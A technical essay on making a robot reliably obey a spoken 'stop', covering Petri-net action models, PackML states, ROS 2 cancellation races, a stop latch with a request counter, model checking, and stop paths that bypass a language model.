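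The system handled unexpected obstacles separately from the X-net. When a simulated proximity sensor detected an unknown object, the Problem Solver added it to the world model, notified the user and made a new plan. Doubleday and colleagues left connecting the two for future work. A real robot would need that connection, because a protective stop also interrupts the action, and a token left in Ongoing would wrongly record the action as still running.

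Researchers are still developing Petri nets for robots. Pelletier and Godary give each skill one place for requests, one for the idle state, one or more for execution, and one for each possible result. Starting the skill must remove the request token. Their software uses the net to compute which states a mission can reach and to check for faults, such as a mission that can't finish successfully. They don't guarantee that this search will end, because a loop that keeps increasing a counter creates new states forever. They also acknowledge that it has been difficult to get Petri nets adopted in industry.

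### PackML

PackML, short for Packaging Machine Language, is a state model that factories already use. An industry group, the Organization for Machine Automation and Control, created it so that machines from different suppliers on a packaging line would have the same states and respond to the same commands. Other kinds of production line have since adopted it. The current edition dates from 2022 and includes a revised state diagram, according to Food Engineering's *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?*

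The OPC Foundation publishes a version for its communication standard, based on the 2015 edition, with 17 working states on three nested levels. The innermost level contains the normal operating states, including Execute, in which the machine does its job. A Stop command at the next level applies to all of these states, and an Abort command at the outermost level applies to nearly every state, so the designer doesn't need to draw a separate stop transition from each one.

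PackML distinguishes four ways of interrupting work. OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines suspending and holding, which the machine can leave without restarting its work cycle, while stopping and aborting are more drastic.

| Command | Usual reason | States | Way back to work | The cup robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | A problem outside the machine, such as a blockage further down the line | Suspending, Suspended | Usually automatic once the problem clears | A chair blocks the route, and the robot waits |
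| Hold | A problem inside the machine, or an operator's decision | Holding, Held | The problem clears, or the operator gives an Unhold command | The user says "stop" and may later say "continue" |
| Stop | A command to bring the machine to a controlled stop | Stopping, Stopped | Reset, then Start | The user cancels the trip |
| Abort | A fault, an Abort command or an emergency stop | Aborting, Aborted | Clear after manual intervention, then Reset, then Start | Someone presses the emergency button |

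When an emergency stop halts the machine, the safety system also sends a signal that changes the recorded state to Aborting, so the record matches what happened. Restarting the machine then takes three separate commands, which makes an accidental restart less likely.

PackML's "suspend" differs from a user's request to suspend an action because a suspended PackML machine normally starts again without an operator. If a designer connected the spoken "stop" to PackML's Suspend, the robot might drive off as soon as someone moved a chair out of its way, even though the user hadn't said "continue". PackML's Hold is the closer match, if the designer lets only the user's command end it.

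A person may also say "stop" while the robot is waiting for the chair to clear its route. The robot's state then needs to change from Suspended to Holding, or it will start moving again when the route clears. The 2015 edition of PackML did not include this transition, but the OPC Foundation added it as an optional extension.

A machine in Suspended or Held may still be moving. PackML forbids it to make products in these states but lets it "dry-cycle", or run without material. That may be acceptable for a bottling machine behind a fence, but a robot arm that moved, even without its cup, would alarm someone who had just told it to stop. Stopped is the only resting state in the table whose definition requires the machine to be stationary, so a robot designer who borrows Held from PackML should add that requirement.

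PackML can also store a stop reason, which is the first event the machine recorded when the interruption began. An X-net's Suspended place cannot store this information. If a chair and the user have both interrupted the trip, PackML's single "first event" wouldn't be enough, because the controller needs to keep both reasons. Removing the chair resolves only one of them.

The same words have different meanings in other state models. In an older job-control model from NIST, the US standards institute, a paused job keeps its place in the schedule, while a held job has reached a checkpoint, lost its place and temporarily released its resources. For the cup robot, those resources might include a clear spot reserved on the blue table. Anyone connecting two systems therefore has to compare the definitions of their states, not just the names.

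### Recording that a robot is still stopping

PackML has a Suspending state before Suspended and a Holding state before Held. Schneider Electric's *PackML Base State Model* calls Suspending and Holding acting states. A machine stays in an acting state until it has finished the steps involved, then enters Suspended or Held. When it resumes, Unsuspending or Unholding gives it time to prepare before it returns to Execute.

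The Move X-net has no state between Ongoing and Suspended. A transition fires in a single indivisible step, so the record changes from one to the other instantly. But "physical actions are not atomic" (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*), and a moving arm takes longer to stop.

In the 2016 system, the Problem Solver takes the token in Suspended to mean that the motion has stopped. This is harmless on a simulated robot that halts at once, but a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² would take half a second to stop, and the record would be wrong until then.

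A person who hears "I have stopped" during that time might reach for the cup while it is still moving. Redirecting the robot could also go wrong, because RestartT is enabled as soon as Suspended has its token. The motion controller would then receive a path that assumes the robot is at rest when it is still moving at nearly full speed. If the controller followed that path exactly, the sudden change of speed could spill the drink.

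The X-net would need one more state place, Suspending, and a place called Standstill that gets a token when sensors show that the robot is at rest. SuspendT would move the state token to Suspending. A new transition, here called Settle, would take the tokens from Suspending and Standstill and add one to Suspended. With these additions, the redirection to the green table runs as follows:

| Event | Places with a token | Robot |
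|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the green table | Ongoing, Suspend, Restart | Moving |
| SuspendT fires | Suspending, Restart | Braking |
| Sensors show that the robot is at rest | Suspending, Restart, Standstill | At rest |
| Settle fires | Suspended, Restart | At rest |
| RestartT fires | Ready | About to head for the green table |

RestartT still needs a token in Suspended, so it can't fire while the robot is braking. The 2016 design already treats an action as done only after the simulator detects that the robot has reached its destination. The change extends this check to stopping.

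The standstill test needs more than one speed reading, because a joint that overshoots and swings back has zero speed for an instant. The controller could require every joint and wheel to stay below a small speed limit for, say, 50 milliseconds. Pelletier and Godary's nets allow this kind of condition, which they call a guard, directly on a transition. The transition can fire only while the guard is true.

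If the brakes fail, the standstill token may never arrive. Suspending therefore needs a time limit, based on how long the robot should take to stop. For the robot that brakes in half a second, a limit of 0.7 seconds would leave some margin. If the robot is still moving after the limit, the controller should treat this as a fault and trigger a stop through the safety circuit. A controller that recorded Suspended as soon as it sent the command could miss this fault.

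## Late, duplicate and conflicting requests

An accurate record of the action's state doesn't help much if requests reach the controller in the wrong order. Each request passes through speech recognition, queues and network links whose delays vary, so the request a user spoke first may arrive second. Users also repeat requests when a robot is slow to react, and the controller may then receive both copies.

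### Four common races

The timelines below use illustrative delays. In the third row, the robot is at rest when the user first speaks.

| Race | Timeline | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" arrives as the action finishes | 0 s: the user says "stop". 0.3 s: the robot reaches the blue table. 0.4 s: "stop" reaches the controller. | The controller finds no ongoing trip, ignores the request and starts lowering the cup. |
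| "Stop" arrives before the controller has accepted the action | 0 s: the user sends the robot to the blue table. 1 s: the user says "stop". 1.2 s: "stop" arrives. 1.5 s: the task arrives. | The controller has nothing to stop at 1.2 s, and the robot sets off at 1.5 s. |
| An old "continue" arrives after a newer "stop" | 0 s: the user says "continue". 0.5 s: the user says "stop". 0.7 s: "stop" arrives. 1.2 s: "continue" arrives. | The robot sets off although the user's last word was "stop". |
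| A new goal starts before the old motion has ended | 0 s: the user asks for the green table. 0.2 s: the controller orders a halt and sends the new path. 0.7 s: the robot would have come to rest. | The robot starts a path planned from rest while it is still moving. |

If someone says "stop" just as the robot reaches the table, the trip ends whichever event the controller processes first, but the order affects what the robot does next. The person probably doesn't want it to go on and lower the cup, so a stop should apply to the whole robot, not only to the action that was running.

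If "stop" arrives before the task it was meant for, the controller has to store it until the task arrives. An old "continue" is harder to detect because it looks like a new one unless the message shows when the user spoke. The extended X-net already prevents the last fault in the table by waiting for the robot to come to a standstill, as long as nothing else can send movement commands while it waits.

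### Leftover tokens in the 2016 design

Doubleday and colleagues argue that their X-net, the executable model of the action, handles races simply. If the user says "continue" when the action isn't suspended, they say, the new token in Resume is "effectively ignored". The token has no effect at first because the ResumeT transition also needs a token in Suspended. But under the ordinary firing rule, the unused token stays in Resume until a transition takes it, and the paper describes no step that clears it.

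Suppose the robot is at rest and the user says "continue" twice because nothing happens straight away:

| Event | Places with a token | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "continue" twice | Suspended, Resume (two tokens) | At rest |
| ResumeT fires | Ongoing, Resume | Heading for the blue table |
| The user says "stop" | Ongoing, Resume, Suspend | Still moving |
| SuspendT fires | Suspended, Resume | Told to stop |
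| ResumeT fires again | Ongoing | Told to continue |

The first ResumeT takes one of the two tokens in Resume and leaves the other. The leftover token undoes the next stop without a new request from the user, who might see the robot slow down briefly and then carry on. Saying "stop" again would work because that token is now gone, which would make the fault hard to reproduce.

Doubleday and colleagues report no such failure. The trace is deduced from their description and the firing rule, and their program may clear unused tokens in a step the paper omits. A demonstration of "stop" followed by a single "continue" would work even if the program had the fault.

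Repeated stops also leave tokens behind. If the user says "stop, stop", the second token stays in Suspend, so the robot starts moving at the next "continue" and immediately halts again. After three stops, the user would have to say "continue" three times. This is a nuisance, but it errs towards keeping the robot still.

A leftover token in Arrived could cause a worse fault. Suppose the user asks for the green table just as the robot reaches the blue one, so that Ongoing, Arrived, Suspend and Restart all hold a token. If SuspendT fires before Finish, RestartT and Start send the robot towards the green table while the token from the blue table is still in Arrived. Finish can then fire and change the record to Done while the robot is driving. The Problem Solver may do nothing about a finished action, so the user's next "stop" might have no effect.

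### Repairing the net

One repair uses a reset arc, an addition to the basic Petri net that empties a place when a transition fires, however many tokens the place holds. With a reset arc from Resume to SuspendT, each stop wipes out any earlier "continue":

| Event | Places with a token | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "stop" | Ongoing, Resume, Suspend | Still moving |
| SuspendT fires and empties Resume | Suspended | Told to stop |
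| The user says "continue" | Suspended, Resume | At rest |
| ResumeT fires | Ongoing | Heading for the blue table |

A second reset arc, from Arrived to RestartT, would keep the arrival at the blue table from ending the trip to the green one.

The first reset arc has a minor drawback. If the user says "stop" and then "continue" before SuspendT has fired, the net discards both the old and the new "continue", and the user has to repeat it. The opposite change, having ResumeT empty Suspend, would be dangerous because a "stop" that arrived just before ResumeT fired would be lost and the robot would drive off.

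Reset arcs can't clear an old "continue" that arrives after SuspendT has fired, or an arrival signal from the blue table that comes in after RestartT has fired. Tokens have no timestamps, so the net can't distinguish a late message from a new one unless the messages carry labels.

### Cancelling an action in ROS 2

The Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that many robot developers build on, does label its goals. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) specify the standard protocol for long-running tasks in ROS 2, the current generation. A program called the action client sends a goal to an action server, which carries it out, reports progress and returns a result. On the cup robot, the client could be the task planner and the server the action controller.

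ROS's *GoalStatus* lists the states a goal can have. A goal becomes Accepted when the server accepts it and Executing when work begins. If the client asks to cancel and the server agrees, the goal becomes Canceling. The final states are Succeeded, Canceled and Aborted, where Aborted means the server ended the goal without an outside request.

None of these is a paused state, so ROS 2 has no built-in equivalent of suspend. A developer can cancel the trip, store the destination elsewhere and later send it as a new goal. Alternatively, the server can accept a separate pause command and hold the robot still while the goal remains in Executing, but programs that read only the standard status then can't tell whether the robot is paused or moving.

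The server answers a cancel request with one of four codes, which ROS's *CancelGoal* defines:

| Code | Meaning | What it means for the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server accepted the request, and at least one goal is now in Canceling | The trip is ending, but the robot may still be moving |
| 1 | The server rejected the request | The trip goes on, so the client needs another way to stop it |
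| 2 | The server doesn't know the goal's ID | The goal may still be on its way to the server |
| 3 | The goal has already ended | The trip is over, but the next action may have begun |

The server returns code 2 when a stop arrives too early and code 3 when it arrives too late. After returning code 2, the server may still receive the delayed goal and start it, so the client should not assume there is nothing to stop. It should remember the failed request and cancel the goal if the server then accepts it.

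Code 0 doesn't show how the goal will end. Biggs and colleagues explain that the client has to check the status or the final result to find out whether the goal reached Canceled. A robot that arrived at the blue table before it could stop may report Succeeded, and one that had a fault while braking may report Aborted, so a client should handle all three final states.

The protocol lets the server finish any shutdown work before it reports the cancellation. The cup robot could use this time to brake, level the cup and confirm standstill. But the server's programmer decides when that work is complete, so Canceled is proof of standstill only if the server's code checks for it first.

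A cancel request with a time but no goal ID cancels every goal the server accepted at or before that time, so an old request doesn't cancel newer goals. However, it also misses any goal that was still in transit when the user said "stop", because the server accepts that goal later.

### How ROS 1 handled the same races

The older actionlib library in ROS 1 sent cancel requests as one-way messages, so the client got no direct reply and had to follow the goal's status instead. According to the library's documentation, the client may miss some status updates and must be able to skip ahead to a later state.

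Unlike ROS 2, actionlib puts a goal in one state, Recalling, if the client asks to cancel it before the server starts processing it, and in another, Preempting, if processing has already started. These names are only partly helpful, because the server's code may accept a goal after a cancel request has arrived. The request can arrive at any time, so the programmer can't be sure whether it came before or after the server accepted the goal.

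Goal IDs were also less reliable in ROS 1. A client could send a goal without an ID, and the server would generate one that the client had no way of knowing, so the client couldn't cancel that goal by ID. In ROS 2, the client always generates the ID, in a format designed to make accidental duplicates very unlikely.

When a programmer redirected a robot by sending a second goal through actionlib's simplified client, the client stopped tracking the first goal but didn't cancel it. This did no harm with the matching simplified server, which runs one goal at a time and replaces the old goal when a new one arrives. But if the server allowed several goals at once and the robot was sent to the blue table and then to the green one, the first trip could stay active while the second began. ROS 2 still leaves the handling of overlapping goals to each server.

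### Faults in the ROS software

Even a sound protocol can fail if the library that implements it has race conditions. The release history of ROS's *rclpy*, the Python library for ROS 2, lists a fix for requests whose replies the calling program never sees. The fix reached three editions of ROS 2 on 21 October 2025. It appears to address rclpy issue 1123, a race between a client and a server whose code runs under separate schedulers. With this fault, a planner that sends a cancel request and waits for the reply would wait forever, even if the robot had stopped. A time limit on every wait would at least let the planner try something else.

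The C++ library has had similar problems. In May 2021, ROS fixed a deadlock (two parts of a program each waiting for the other) that could occur while a server was handling a cancel request. The same release made servers reject a cancel request if the goal couldn't move to Canceling. Before that, a client could apparently be told that its cancel request had been accepted even though the goal carried on as before. Another fix two months later addressed a race condition that occasionally lost a goal's final result. ROS's *Changelog for package rclcpp_action* also lists a race condition from 2024, between a client deleting its record of a goal and new feedback arriving for that goal.

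Some delays come from how developers use the library. In a discussion on ROS Answers, a developer's Python program couldn't handle other messages while it was working on an action goal, because it ran everything on a single thread. The answer concerns ordinary sensor messages, but a cancel request needs the same kind of handling and would presumably wait too. If the user said "stop" 5 seconds into a 20-second trip, the server would process the request after the robot had arrived. At 0.25 m/s, the robot would carry the cup another 3.75 m.

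The suggested remedy is a scheduler with several threads, so one can receive messages while another runs the trip. The trip's code must also check regularly for cancel requests. Beginners may not think of this, since the official Python demonstration server had no cancel handler until ROS added one in September 2025.

### A stop latch and a request counter

A robot can handle all four races with a stop latch and a counter. The latch is a stored stop signal that blocks motion until someone deliberately clears it. The counter goes up with every stop, and each request or movement carries the counter value from when it originated. A message with an old value is out of date, no matter when it arrives.

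Only one process, here called the owner, may change the latch, the counter or the goal. It finishes handling each message before it starts the next. The drivers are the programs that send movement commands to the arm and wheel motors.

```text
OWNER
latch = on; counter = 0; goal = none; waiting = no

stop():
    latch = on
    waiting = no
    counter = counter + 1
    send brake(counter) to the drivers

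new_goal(g, n):                  # from the user
    if n == counter:
        stop()
        goal = g
        waiting = yes

resume(n):                       # from the user
    if n == counter and latch == on
       and goal != none and standstill():
        latch = off
        waiting = no
        send release(counter) to the drivers and planner

when waiting == yes and standstill():
    resume(counter)

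finished(n):                     # from the planner
    if n == counter:
        latch = on
        goal = none
        send brake(counter) to the drivers

EACH DRIVER
newest = 0; blocked = yes

brake(n):
    newest = max(newest, n)
    blocked = yes
    discard queued movements
    brake to rest and confirm n

release(n):
    if n == newest:
        blocked = no

move(m, n):
    if blocked == no and n == newest:
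        carry out m
```

The standstill() test succeeds only when every driver has confirmed the current counter value and sensors show that the arm and wheels are at rest. The other physical checks before motion would go in the same place.

The owner accepts every "stop", so a "stop" needs no number. A "continue" carries the number that was current when the user began to speak. If the front end added the number only after transcribing the sentence, a "continue" begun before a newer "stop" but transcribed after it could get the number created by that "stop", and the owner would treat it as current.

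The planner and the neural network get their number from the last release message. They can't use a new number until the owner has accepted a "continue" or a new goal, so a planner that still lists the blue table as unfinished can't restart the robot by itself. The network labels each action chunk with the number it had when it began computing that chunk.

The table below shows how the protocol handles a bad sequence of requests. The robot starts at rest after an earlier stop, with the latch on, the counter at 1 and the blue table as its goal. "Stop" takes a faster route than other sentences.

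| Time | Event | Latch | Counter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The user says "continue" (label 1) | On | 1 | The robot stays at rest |
| 0.8 s | The user repeats "continue" (label 1) | On | 1 | The robot stays at rest |
| 1.0 s | The first "continue" reaches the owner | Off | 1 | The robot sets off |
| 1.9 s | The network starts computing a chunk (label 1) | Off | 1 | The robot keeps moving |
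| 2.1 s | "Stop" reaches the owner | On | 2 | The drivers brake and clear their queues |
| 2.2 s | The chunk reaches the drivers | On | 2 | The drivers discard it |
| 2.3 s | The drivers and sensors confirm standstill | On | 2 | The robot is at rest |
| 2.4 s | The second "continue" reaches the owner | On | 2 | The owner refuses it, because 1 ≠ 2 |
| 4.0 s | The user says "continue" (label 2) | On | 2 | The robot stays at rest |
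| 5.0 s | This "continue" reaches the owner | Off | 2 | The robot sets off |

At 2.4 seconds, the latch is on, the robot has a goal and it has come to rest. If the controller checked only these conditions and not the counter, the robot would set off again 0.3 seconds after receiving "stop".

The same labels also handle the other race conditions. If "stop" arrives before the task it was meant for, the counter rises and the owner rejects the task on arrival. If "stop" arrives as the robot reaches the table, the planner's instruction to lower the cup has an old number, so the drivers discard it. When the user requests the green table, the system first stops the robot and waits until it is stationary. If the user says "stop" again during the wait, the robot stays put but keeps the green table as its goal.

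This protocol will sometimes refuse a request that the user meant. Someone who says "stop" and then quickly says "continue" may say "continue" before the front end has received the new number or the robot has come to rest. The front end should report the refusal, since people may keep repeating "continue" if the robot silently ignores it. This inconvenience seems acceptable, because repeating "continue" takes only a second or two, while a lost "stop" could cause an injury.

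Two failures need separate handling. If the owner crashes and starts again with the counter at zero, old messages may match the new values. A random session number, chosen at each start and sent with the counter, would prevent this. If a brake message never reaches the drivers, raising the counter has no effect. The time limit on stopping, described earlier, would reveal that the robot is still moving, and the drivers should also brake by themselves when they lose contact with the owner.

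### What model checking can prove

Testing is a poor way to find races because each test run covers only one possible order of steps, and the number of possible orders grows quickly. The steps of two processes can interleave in 252 ways if each process takes 5 steps, and in 184,756 ways if each takes 10.

Model checking is an automatic search through all of them. The designer writes a simplified model of the system and a property that should always hold. The software starts from the initial state, applies every possible next step, and repeats this for each new state it reaches. If a state breaks the property, the software prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model.

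The Move X-net is small enough to search exhaustively with little effort. Its state token can be in four places, and if Suspend, Resume, Restart and Arrived hold at most one token each, there are 4 × 2⁴ = 64 combinations. The designer could add a marker that records whether the user has said "continue" since the last "stop", then search for any case where the action resumes when the user has not. The search would soon find that a leftover token in Resume allows this.

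For the counter protocol, a useful property to check is that no driver carries out a movement whose number is older than the newest stop it has received. The checker would find a counterexample to the property that no movement occurs once the owner has set the latch. No protocol could satisfy that property, because the brake message takes time to reach the drivers.

The counter can increase without limit, but the designer can keep the search finite by restricting the model to, say, three stops and a handful of requests. The result then covers only sequences within those bounds, although most mistakes in a protocol this small would probably appear in those sequences.

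The Model Checking Contest, which compares tools of this kind, includes a Petri net of concurrent processes that manipulate robots. It has 15 places and 11 transitions, about the size of the X-net, while another model in the contest has up to 1,024 places and 196,608 transitions. These models are benchmarks for the tools, so solving the robot model shows that a tool can search such a net but does not show that a robot is safe.

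A proof about the model also depends on what the designer put into the model. If the model assumes that messages arrive in the order the user spoke them, an old "continue" can never arrive after a newer "stop", and the checker will approve a protocol that fails on the real robot. The 2021 deadlock in the ROS library came from the way the program locked its data, so a model that contained only goals and cancel requests would not have revealed it. To prove that every stop command brings the robot to a standstill, the designer has to assume that the brake message arrives and the brakes work. An ordinary model can't show how long this takes, because it records the order of events but not the time between them.

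## Keeping the stop path independent of the language front end

The stop latch and the counter take effect only once "stop" reaches the controller. Until then, the robot keeps carrying the cup. If the word has to pass through a language model first, it can take several seconds to arrive, or it may never arrive because the model has hung or misread the request.

### The route through the language model

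A spoken request usually goes through four stages. A speech detector identifies when someone is talking and when the sentence has ended, and a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model then interprets the text, and other software sends the resulting command to the robot's controller.

Moncada-Ramirez, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2026), in *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol*, timed the last two stages on Sancho, a wheeled robot in an office. Its language model begins each task by writing a short statement of what the robot is about to do, which took 2.51 seconds on average. When the user told Sancho to return to its starting point, the model spent 2.76 seconds on this statement and 1.56 seconds on further reasoning, so it apparently worked for about 4.3 seconds before the robot moved. Passing messages between parts of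 the system took another 0.17 seconds on average.

These timings start from text, so they leave out speech detection and transcription. The table fills in those two stages with assumed values.

| Stage | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the sentence | 0.5 s | Assumed |
| Transcription | 0.3 s | Assumed |
| Model inference | 4.3 s | Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues, one driving request |
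| Dispatch | 0.2 s | Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues, average of three requests, rounded up |
| Total | 5.3 s | |

At 0.25 m/s, the cup travels about 1.3 m in 5.3 seconds. Even if the first two stages took no time, it would travel more than a metre. The delay could be much longer if the agent handled only one request at a time, because "stop" would have to wait for the current drive to finish. Sancho's completed requests averaged 22 seconds of driving.

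Checks that make a language model more reliable can also make it slower. In *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment*, Garcia, Cocola and Aceta (2026) describe a spoken assistant they built for people who teach tasks to an industrial arm. One call to a language model identifies the action the operator wants, fixed rules check whether that action is allowed at that point, and a second call writes the reply.

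With one small model, this raised the share of correctly chosen actions from 51% to 89% when operators gave vague or deliberately misleading input. It also added roughly 2 to 5 seconds per turn with most of the models, and 39 and 45 seconds with the two slowest. Faster hardware would shorten these times. The assistant sends the command and the reply in one message, so the robot apparently has to wait for a reply it doesn't need. Garcia and colleagues leave cancelling a demonstration for future work.

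Language models also misread requests that people make during a task. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 typed commands to a simulated household robot, including interruptions, and tested whether two models could translate each command into the right sequence of actions. GPT-5 mini got 67% exactly right and Qwen3 got 59%, and both had trouble with commands given while the robot was carrying out a plan.

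During data collection, for example, a user watched the robot carry an egg and typed "actually take it to the pot". The model planned to pick up the egg, which the robot was already holding. The scoring was strict, since choosing the wrong one of two potatoes counted as a failure. "Stop" is also easier to interpret than most of these commands, but people often interrupt with sentences like these.

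### A button or enabling switch

An emergency stop button wired to the safety circuit doesn't depend on the language model. Neither does an enabling switch, which lets the robot move only while a person holds it in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the motion. This suits a technician working next to an arm, but at home few people would want to hold a switch for the cup's whole trip.

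The effect of an emergency stop depends on the robot. The button for AgiBot's X2 humanoid is on the remote control. Pressing it removes the force from every joint, and the robot, which weighs at least 35 kg, collapses. Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ has a button on its rear that makes the joints resist movement and ignore commands. The company tells users to allow about 1 m for safety-related stops on flat ground.

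A button also fails if nobody can reach it or knows how to use it. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* tells users to keep the emergency stop within reach during first tests and to check that it halts the robot before they drive the robot remotely or let it navigate.

A few weeks before 18 March 2026, staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had trouble stopping a dancing humanoid robot. It knocked plates and chopsticks off a table, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, which draws on CNBC and NBC News, describes three waiters dragging the robot away by a strap at its neck while its arms and legs kept moving.

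The robot may have been working as programmed. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that, according to employees, a colleague had selected the high-energy dance by accident. In a statement to NBC News, carried by ThePrint, the company denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control and said it was closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. Both accounts can be true, since a robot can correctly perform a dance that was selected by mistake and needs more space than it has.

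It is unclear why the staff dragged the robot away instead of switching it off. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* describes them fumbling with a remote control, while other coverage mentions a phone app. According to HotNews.ro, NBC technology analyst Joanna Stern said that the robot should have a kill switch but that the staff didn't seem to know how to use it. She was judging from the video, and it is not known whether anyone tried an emergency stop.

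The waiters had to intervene by hand while their robot was moving, which AgiBot forbids with its X2. But if their robot had an emergency stop like the X2's, pressing it would have made the heavy machine fall beside the diners. A restaurant needs a stop that leaves the robot standing and a control that every waiter can find.

### A keyword detector with a priority channel

The cup robot's user may be across the room with both hands full, so a spoken stop is still useful. A keyword detector can provide one without a language model by listening for a few fixed words.

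*Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters, 2023) describes a voice-command system for a Franka robot arm. The speech recogniser accepted only words useful for commanding the robot. Most commands joined a queue, but the stop command bypassed it through a separate high-priority channel and immediately started a braking movement.

A priority channel lets a stop command skip ahead of earlier commands, but the software still has to recognise the word first. The 2023 system also allowed for natural pauses in speech, which probably added some delay. Telkes and colleagues don't report how long the robot took to come to a standstill after the user spoke the stop word. A detector built only for stop words could react before the user finishes the sentence.

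In a test with one non-native English speaker, the system recognised "stop execution" ten times out of ten, both in quiet and in noise like that of a busy restaurant. It recognised "open tool" only seven times out of ten in the noise. Short phrases that sound unlike other commands therefore seem a good choice for a stop command.

Stop commands also have to be phrases people will use. On the published command list, "stop execution" halts the motion and "stop robot" shuts the robot down, but "stop" by itself doesn't appear. Someone who sees a cup tipping will probably shout "stop", "no" or "wait". The software allows several words to trigger the same action, so a designer could add all three.

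If the language model hangs or misreads a sentence, the detector can still stop the robot, provided it has its own process, its own access to the microphone, and processing power that the language model can't use up. The 2016 system ran its language software separately from the action software, but "stop" still had to pass through the full parser, so a hung parser would have blocked it.

### A cancel message in the agent protocol

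Sancho's user can stop a task from a screen. The user's app connects to the robot's agent through the Agent-Client Protocol, which Zed Industries and JetBrains created for AI coding assistants. The protocol has a separate message type for cancelling, with a fixed meaning, so the language model doesn't have to interpret it.

Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues report one session in which a user cancelled a task. The robot, Sancho, had delivered a spoken message and was driving back when the user remembered something else to say. The user cancelled the return trip about 12 seconds in, the robot halted, and the user gave it a new order with the missing detail. Moncada-Ramirez and colleagues call the halt immediate but don't report how long the robot took to stop after the cancel message. The protocol's average overhead of 1 millisecond covers only message handling.

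The cancel message still has to pass through the software that runs the language model. If that software can receive messages while it waits for the model, the user can cancel even when the model has hung. If it waits on its only thread, it can't process the cancel message until the wait ends, as in the Python example from ROS. A lost network connection would also block the message. The design leaves emergency stops to simpler, predictable components near the hardware, which seems right.

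A cancel message helps only a user who has the app open. A keyword detector could send the same message when someone says "stop". This would work hands-free and give the word a fixed meaning, but suspending the task is still a better default for a spoken "stop" than cancelling it.

### A second model that listens while the first acts

*VITA-E*, the system with two copies of one model, keeps the language model in the stop path. Both copies run on the same server. The active copy and another neural network together produce the movements of a Fourier GR2 humanoid. The standby copy listens to the user and can either answer a question while the robot keeps working or interrupt the active copy.

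The model starts each response with a special token that the surrounding software treats as a command. There are separate tokens for a spoken answer, a physical action, a halt and the end of a task. The halt token ends the active copy's action loop, but the robot also needs the final halt command because it may still be partway through a 16-movement action chunk.

The developers had to train the model to output a halt token when told to stop. They took recordings of robot movements, inserted an instruction such as "Stop!" at a random point, and set the halt token followed by a short confirmation as the correct response. In a separate test, people judged the models' responses to emergency stops. The original model responded correctly 0% of the time, and the trained model 100%. One of the original model's incorrect replies was that it couldn't interact with the physical world.

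The team then tested the complete system on the humanoid, with 30 trials of each task:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Interrupting the robot's speech | 30 of 30 |
| Stopping its movement | 30 of 30 |
| Switching to another physical task | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |

In the failed task switches, the model mistook the new order for conversation and replied without changing what the robot was doing. If it made the same mistake with "stop", which didn't happen in these trials, the robot would keep moving while the model replied that it had understood.

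*VITA-E* also reports an average delay of 2.26 seconds for spoken replies over ten tests, but it does not report how long the robot takes to come to rest after a stop request. The model outputs the halt token first, so a stop could begin before the reply is ready. The paper claims that all motion ceases instantly, but a moving arm needs time to brake.

Thirty successes in thirty trials don't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

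*(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095*

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. The ten successes with "stop execution" in noise are compatible with a rate as high as about 26%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one stop in a thousand fails, a team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to speakers, rooms and tasks like those in the trials.

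The second copy, kept on standby, can process "stop" while the active copy is busy with a movement. But both copies come from the same model, so they will probably misinterpret the same sentences, and a server crash disables both. The paper doesn't make clear which part sends the final halt command. If that command depends on the active copy, the stop could be blocked when that copy hangs. Running two copies also takes more computing power.

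The four designs fail in different ways:

| Design | If the language model hangs | If it misreads the request | Other ways to lose the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button or enabling switch | Still works | Still works | Nobody can reach the button or knows how to use it |
| Keyword detector and priority channel | Still works if it runs separately | Still works | Noise, an unlisted word, a faulty microphone |
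| Cancel message | Works if the software around the model still responds | Still works | The app is closed or the connection is down |
| Second listening model | May work if only the active copy hangs | Fails | Noise, a server crash, a faulty microphone |

### When to halt on an uncertain "stop"

Detection of the word "stop" is rarely certain, so the detector gives each sound a score, and the designer has to choose how high the score must be before the robot halts. *VITA-E* tests whether the robot stops when a person asks but not how often it stops when nobody has asked, so a robot that halted at every sound would pass despite being useless.

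Let *p* be the probability that the user really wants the robot to stop. An unnecessary halt costs *C_false*, and a missed stop costs *C_miss*. If the robot halts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_false*. If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C_miss*. Halting is cheaper when:

*(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)*

Suppose an unnecessary halt, which wastes a few seconds, has a loss of 1, and a missed stop, which spills coffee and perhaps causes a minor burn, has a loss of 50. The robot should then halt if the probability that the user asked it to stop is above 1/51, or about 2%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 for halting and 2.5 for carrying on, so the robot should halt even though the user probably said something else.

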